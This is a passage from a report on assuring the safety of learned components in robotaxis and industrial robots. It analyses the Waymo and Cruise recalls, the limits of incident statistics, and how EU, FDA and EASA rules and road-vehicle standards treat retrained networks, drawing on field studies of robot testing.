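But that argument depends on a rate that Waymo had not published, and Waymo could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops when children are travelling. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises the company for continuing after "at least two failed attempts to fix it". The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring, because a child who steps out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the last moment, when even a car with a working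 detection system has little time to stop.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going. The same day, before it had a permanent fix, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the school-bus case, by contrast, 44 days passed between the first known event and the first installation of the fix, and that case's recall report lists no restriction during that time.

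### Closed freeway lanes

A second Waymo recall in 2026 shows that restricting operation helps only while the restriction lasts. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

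The first measures seem to have dealt mainly with closures Waymo could learn about in advance. They did not prevent the broader event, a car entering a construction zone at speed. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one. This report does not attribute the fault to a learned component either.

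The second, broader remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that it may already be in one, which reduces the danger even if it failed to recognise the zone at the entrance. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The report was filed on 2 July, too soon to show how well the remedy works.

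### A safe manoeuvre that caused harm

In the 2023 Cruise crash, a manoeuvre that engineers had intended as a precaution was dangerous. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres.

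In its November 2023 recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. After such a collision, the car was meant to move out of traffic so that other vehicles would not hit it. This manoeuvre reduces risk in many crashes, but its safety depends on nobody being under or against the car, and the system did not detect that someone was. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still after a crash like this one.

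Like the driverless cart that brakes on a bend, the Cruise car had a fallback that was unsafe in the situation where it took over. Engineers can add the missing condition that, after any contact with a person, the car must stay where it is until independent evidence shows that the space under and around it is clear. A waiting car may block an ambulance or get hit from behind, so the risk model has to include the dangers of both moving and waiting.

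The case also shows how much a case report depends on disclosure. In its first written reports to NHTSA, Cruise did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An engineer who had read only those reports would have studied the first impact and had no reason to question the pull-over manoeuvre.

### Why a list of incidents does not give a rate

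A single well-documented case can reveal a failure mechanism and a property that engineers forgot to check, but it cannot show how often the mechanism causes harm. Cruise knew the mechanism behind its crash in detail, yet its estimate of how often a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen still ranged from once in every 10 million miles to once in every 100 million.

The same caution applies to NHTSA's finding that most of the school-bus incidents came after the fix. Suppose a fleet has 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Sixty per cent of the incidents come after the fix, but the weekly number has fallen by half. If the fleet also meets twice as many buses a week as before, the rate per encounter has fallen by three quarters. Publicity can also raise the count, because people report more incidents once they know to look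 for them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the real totals are confidential.

The Austin figures do not show whether the fix worked either. The district counted 19 incidents in about 13 weeks, then five more in the next eight weeks. If holidays closed the schools for three of those eight weeks, the old rate would have produced between seven and eight incidents in the other five weeks. Even if the fix had no effect, five or fewer incidents would then occur by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

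Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March is better evidence of improvement. That period, up to early November, included roughly 20 school weeks, so even one citation every two weeks would have added up to about 10. But an incident does not always lead to a citation, as the event of 22 September shows. Nor can we tell from the absence of citations which change helped. The statement is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, since most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March.

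The comparison with human drivers also lacks a denominator. Waymo's cars passed 24 buses in the first half of the school year, when all drivers together would have passed about 3,500. If Waymo's cars made up 1 per cent of the traffic meeting stopped buses, the average rate would predict 35 passes, so 24 would be better than average. If they made up 0.2 per cent, it would predict 7, and 24 would be more than three times as high. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version it was using in each incident. If investigators also had the number of encounters for each version, they could calculate whether the rate fell after the fix.

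## Laws, standards and reported practice

US federal law let Waymo install its school-bus fix without prior approval, and NHTSA examined the result afterwards. But makers of aircraft, many medical devices and some industrial machines need an outside body to approve a product before they sell it. If the product contains a learned component, the rules must also specify which later changes that approval covers.

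### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. According to *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025), AI in a product is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and needs an assessment by an outside body.

Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must manage risk for as long as the system is in use. They must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, judge the remaining risk, and revise the assessment using data from operation. If the system keeps learning after sale, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a robot has such a loop if it stores only the pictures in which it has detected a hand.

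A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It exempts changes that result from continued learning, as long as the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. It does not specify how precise the plan must be. An assessor could check a limit on how far the network's weights can move, but not a statement that the robot will learn from its workers.

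High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers also need a plan for collecting and analysing performance data after sale, and must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027. If a model of system is on the market before the rules apply, companies may keep selling it under an exemption that ends if its design changes significantly. This gives them a reason not to retrain an old network, even to remove a blind spot, because retraining might bring the whole system under the new rules.

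### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. Robot makers will instead follow the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 (RISE, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*). The European Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028. These must include requirements such as risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and incident reporting (Northern Ireland Department for the Economy, 2026).

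*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026) are less confident. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, they object that workers have no equivalent AI-specific safeguards until the new requirements take effect. Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The delay is a weak objection, because the AI Act's own rules for products now start on the same date. Their concern about the content of the requirements is stronger, since nobody yet knows exactly how the Commission will rewrite each one.

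The Commission does not have to carry over the AI Act's rule on which changes need a new assessment, so machines depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. This is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a factory that retrains its own robot could become the robot's legal manufacturer. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that those who modify machinery will have to assess risk.

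The Regulation already has some rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and learning must not change its settings in ways that could be hazardous. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* notes that machines must collect evidence even of authorised interventions in this software.

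Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. Wolny and colleagues, who include staff of two German federal agencies, apply it only to systems that continue learning in use. The testing company Intertek (2025) also applies it to networks that stay fixed after training. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives consider the matter open. The definition affects who has to assess the sorting robot's hand detector. On Intertek's reading, the detector needs an outside assessment because it is a learned safety component. On the narrower reading, a fixed detector might still need one if it isn't covered by a harmonised standard, which is a standard the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. The narrower reading fits the word "evolving" better, but leaves unclear how to treat a network that engineers retrain every month.

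Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, describe three routes to approval, in which an outside body examines a sample of the product, each individual unit, or the manufacturer's quality management system. The last route seems best suited to frequent updates, because the body examines how the company develops and checks its products. However, the paper reports that such bodies have not yet accepted any systematic method for assessing AI, and that too few of them may be available.

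### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Congress authorised it in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists the intended changes and describes how the company will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each new version. In the plan, the manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

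Suppose a network finds tumours in scans from two types of scanner. The plan might allow retraining for a third type if the new version finds at least 95 per cent of tumours on each of the three. A version would fail if it averaged 97 per cent but found only 91 per cent on one type. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release a version that passes without a new submission. Under the ordinary rules, a change outside the plan requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

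A plan can cover automatic changes and changes made at only one hospital. The company keeps test records for each version and monitors performance as the plan describes. It must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, generally within 30 days.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, but only if training is complete before approval, which excludes online learning. In November 2025, the agency proposed turning the guidance into formal specifications. Applicants have to define the operating domain, assess how failures could affect the aircraft, and show that the training data represent the domain. They also have to plan which data to record in service so that they can keep checking the safety assessment.

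A retrained network is a change to the aircraft's design. Under aviation's general rules, a change that appreciably affects airworthiness is major and needs a fuller approval than a minor one. EASA's guidance has no counterpart to the FDA's plan. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but leaves aviation's own approval procedures in place.

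### Retraining the sorting robot

Suppose the sorting robot's vision network detects both objects and hands, and the maker assessed it under lighting of at least 300 lux. The factory adds a beige rubber part to the belt, and engineers retrain the network to recognise it. The part is harmless, but the retrained network might mistake a hand for it. The maker therefore has to test whether the robot sorts the part correctly and repeat the hand-detection tests, including the limit of two missed pictures in a row.

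A second factory then buys the robot. Its night shift works at 80 lux, so the engineers retrain the network on darker pictures. Only the Machinery Regulation would apply to this robot by law. The other rows of the table show how other rules would treat the same changes to a comparable product that they covered.

| Rules | New rubber part | New factory at 80 lux |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No new assessment if the original one covered adding objects | New assessment if the original one did not cover such light and the change affects compliance |
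| Machinery Regulation | Not a substantial modification if the maker planned it | Substantial if unplanned, more dangerous, and in need of a device such as an extra scanner that alters the safety controls |
| FDA change plan | Release if the plan lists new objects and the network passes its tests | Probably a new submission, unless the plan covers this light level |
| EASA guidance | A design change to classify and approve | The same, with a wider operating domain, new data and a new safety assessment |

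Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that is not a substantial modification can still need approval. If an outside body has certified a sample of the robot, the maker must tell that body about any change that may affect safety.

The maker could have planned for 80 lux from the start, but would have needed pictures and closed-loop tests at that light level. A plan to adapt the robot to "any factory" would not specify which conditions to test. It may be simpler to keep the old network and install lamps that bring the second factory up to 300 lux.

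The required records would help to check the result. The version log would show which network was running on a given night, but the maker would need to keep the decision data for longer than the required year to compare this winter's dark shifts with last winter's.

### What the road-vehicle standards add

Three voluntary standards give developers of road vehicles more detailed guidance on what to analyse. ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun makes a camera miss a pedestrian. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk, and keep looking for unknown conditions after release. ISO/PAS 8800 applies this thinking to AI components and describes safety-related properties that developers can use to build an assurance case. UL 4600 helps an assessor check whether the case for the whole vehicle is reasonably complete,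 and ties safety performance indicators to the claims in that case.

None of these standards sets a number of test miles or a maximum rate of missed pedestrians that would count as safe enough for every vehicle. The developer chooses the evidence and has to justify the choice. This is sensible, because a delivery robot at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway need different evidence. But it means two companies can follow the same standard with very different amounts of testing. Wolny and colleagues warn that following such guidance can hardly guarantee a strong argument, or one that an approval body will accept.

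They still recommend assurance cases for machinery, where such cases are rare, but acknowledge that empirical evidence for their value is weak. Locherer and colleagues suggest an indicator that could help keep such a case up to date by signalling a problem if a detector misses a person in, for example, five successive pictures. The sorting robot's workcell can tolerate only two such misses in a row, so a threshold of five would signal the problem too late. A number from a general example therefore cannot replace the hazard analysis of a particular machine.

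### Does risk analysis steer testing?

*Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, is the most detailed field study of this question. It follows a disinfection robot from the start-up Kelo. The robot's ultraviolet lamps can injure people, so a camera system switches the lamps off when it detects anyone nearby. The researchers interviewed three of the robot's developers about how they design and run tests, and examined the records of a ten-month test campaign.

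Kelo's engineers rated the likelihood and severity of failures and hazards, and used the ratings to decide which features to test first. They tested person detection the most because it is important for safety. They also compared each sensor's range with the distance at which the lamps become dangerous, and concentrated on distances where detection was uncertain.

The team supplemented its risk assessment with exploratory sessions, in which a developer tried to make the robot fail in ways the assessment might have missed and added useful cases to the formal tests. The team ran more variations than it had written down in advance. Even so, the documented person-detection tests all took place in one room, in natural light, with one person, so they provide little evidence of how well the robot would detect people in a hospital corridor at night.

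The link from test results back to the risk analysis was weaker. The company had built a tool to connect requirements, risk analysis, software faults and test runs, but used it only occasionally because entering the data took too long. Developers matched log files to test reports by hand, mostly by date and time. Ortega and colleagues found log files named in the reports for only 117 of 238 recorded runs. The 16 formal incident reports mainly concerned hardware, while the test reports covered mostly software failures. Some perception failures may therefore never have led anyone to revise the risk analysis, but the study does not trace individual cases far enough to establish this.

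*Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger survey, which asked 82 robotics developers how they use simulators and what gets in the way. Of these, 84 per cent used simulation for testing. Common obstacles included the gap between simulation and reality, results that developers could not reproduce, and cost. The answers do not show whether developers used a risk model to choose which situations to simulate.

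### Tests that change with the model

Retraining can also make a test fail when the system is still safe. Berglund, Grube and colleagues studied this at Zenseact, a Swedish driving-software company, in *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They interviewed nine employees from five teams for about an hour each, asking what makes tests hard to maintain and why some give inconsistent results. They also examined eight test cases and six internal discussions.

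At Zenseact, one group of teams trains the networks and another develops functions such as emergency braking. Suppose a test expects the car to brake 20 seconds into a recorded scene. After retraining, it brakes at 20.1 seconds and the test fails. The team that trained the network may not know whether the delay is dangerous, so it has to ask the braking team. At first, the teams had no clear procedure for this, and one engineer described frustrating attempts to merge even a simple model update. The teams later agreed on a way of working together.

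Engineers often responded to such failures by changing the test's tolerance, the range of results that counts as a pass. Seven of the eight tests had a tolerance, and 41 of the 56 updates to those seven changed it. One test needed 14 updates in nine months. Another, which used recorded positions to calculate in advance where the car should brake, needed one in five months. Calculating the braking point this way is promising, but the two tests covered different functions, so the comparison does not prove that it reduced the number of updates.

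A tolerance calculated from the hazard analysis is also safer. In the sorting robot's workcell, the arm can hit someone if it starts braking more than 0.08 seconds late. If engineers widen the tolerance to 0.1 seconds because a retrained network keeps failing the test, the test will pass versions that brake too late. Engineers should be free to widen a tolerance based only on the old version's behavior, but they should change one based on the hazard analysis only when that analysis changes.

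In a discussion about testing, an engineer at Zenseact warned that "even if the network statistically improves, it can degrade in one particular sequence". Berglund and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tests of critical situations alongside statistical measures.

These two field studies help show how engineers work, but they cover only twelve interviewees at two companies. The Zenseact participants were chosen partly for their availability, and Kelo's robot was still being developed from a prototype into a product. Neither study measured whether better-maintained tests or better records prevented injuries. There is even less evidence on whether data from customers' machines reach the people responsible for safety, because Kelo's records came from its own tests and the Zenseact study did not examine this.

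### Approving the plan or the version

The best-known argument for approving changes in advance is speed. If a network misses a dark glove 12 times a month and a new assessment takes three months, workers face about 36 more misses unless the factory restricts the robot in the meantime. A less obvious advantage is that the company must commit to pass marks before it sees the results, so it cannot choose the test on which its new version looks best or widen a tolerance after a failure.

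The strongest argument for reassessing each version is that a plan can test only for problems somebody foresaw. Waymo changed how its cars predicted other road users, and the change led the cars to drive past school buses. It could easily have passed every test in a plan to "improve predictions". The tests in a plan can also be too weak. Six of the planners that Li and colleagues updated would have passed tests that relied on stored data, but all six did worse in closed-loop tests.

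An outside assessor would catch these problems only by running a test the company had left out, or by asking about parts of the system the company considered unaffected. An assessor who looked at the same stored-data score would approve the same six planners. Published comparisons of the harm under each approach are hard to find, so the case for either rests on reasoning and examples like these.

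Advance approval of an update is easiest to defend when the update stays within the assessed operating domain, closed-loop tests cover the serious hazards, and an independent safeguard limits the damage from a bad version. The rubber part example could meet these conditions. The dark factory example would not if nobody had tested the robot at 80 lux, and an update that replaced the safeguard would not either.

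No outside body could reassess every version of a component that learns online, as CORAL's classifier does. Regulators can approve limits on what such a component may learn and do, or keep online learning out of safety functions altogether. EASA's guidance does the latter for now by leaving online learning out of scope.
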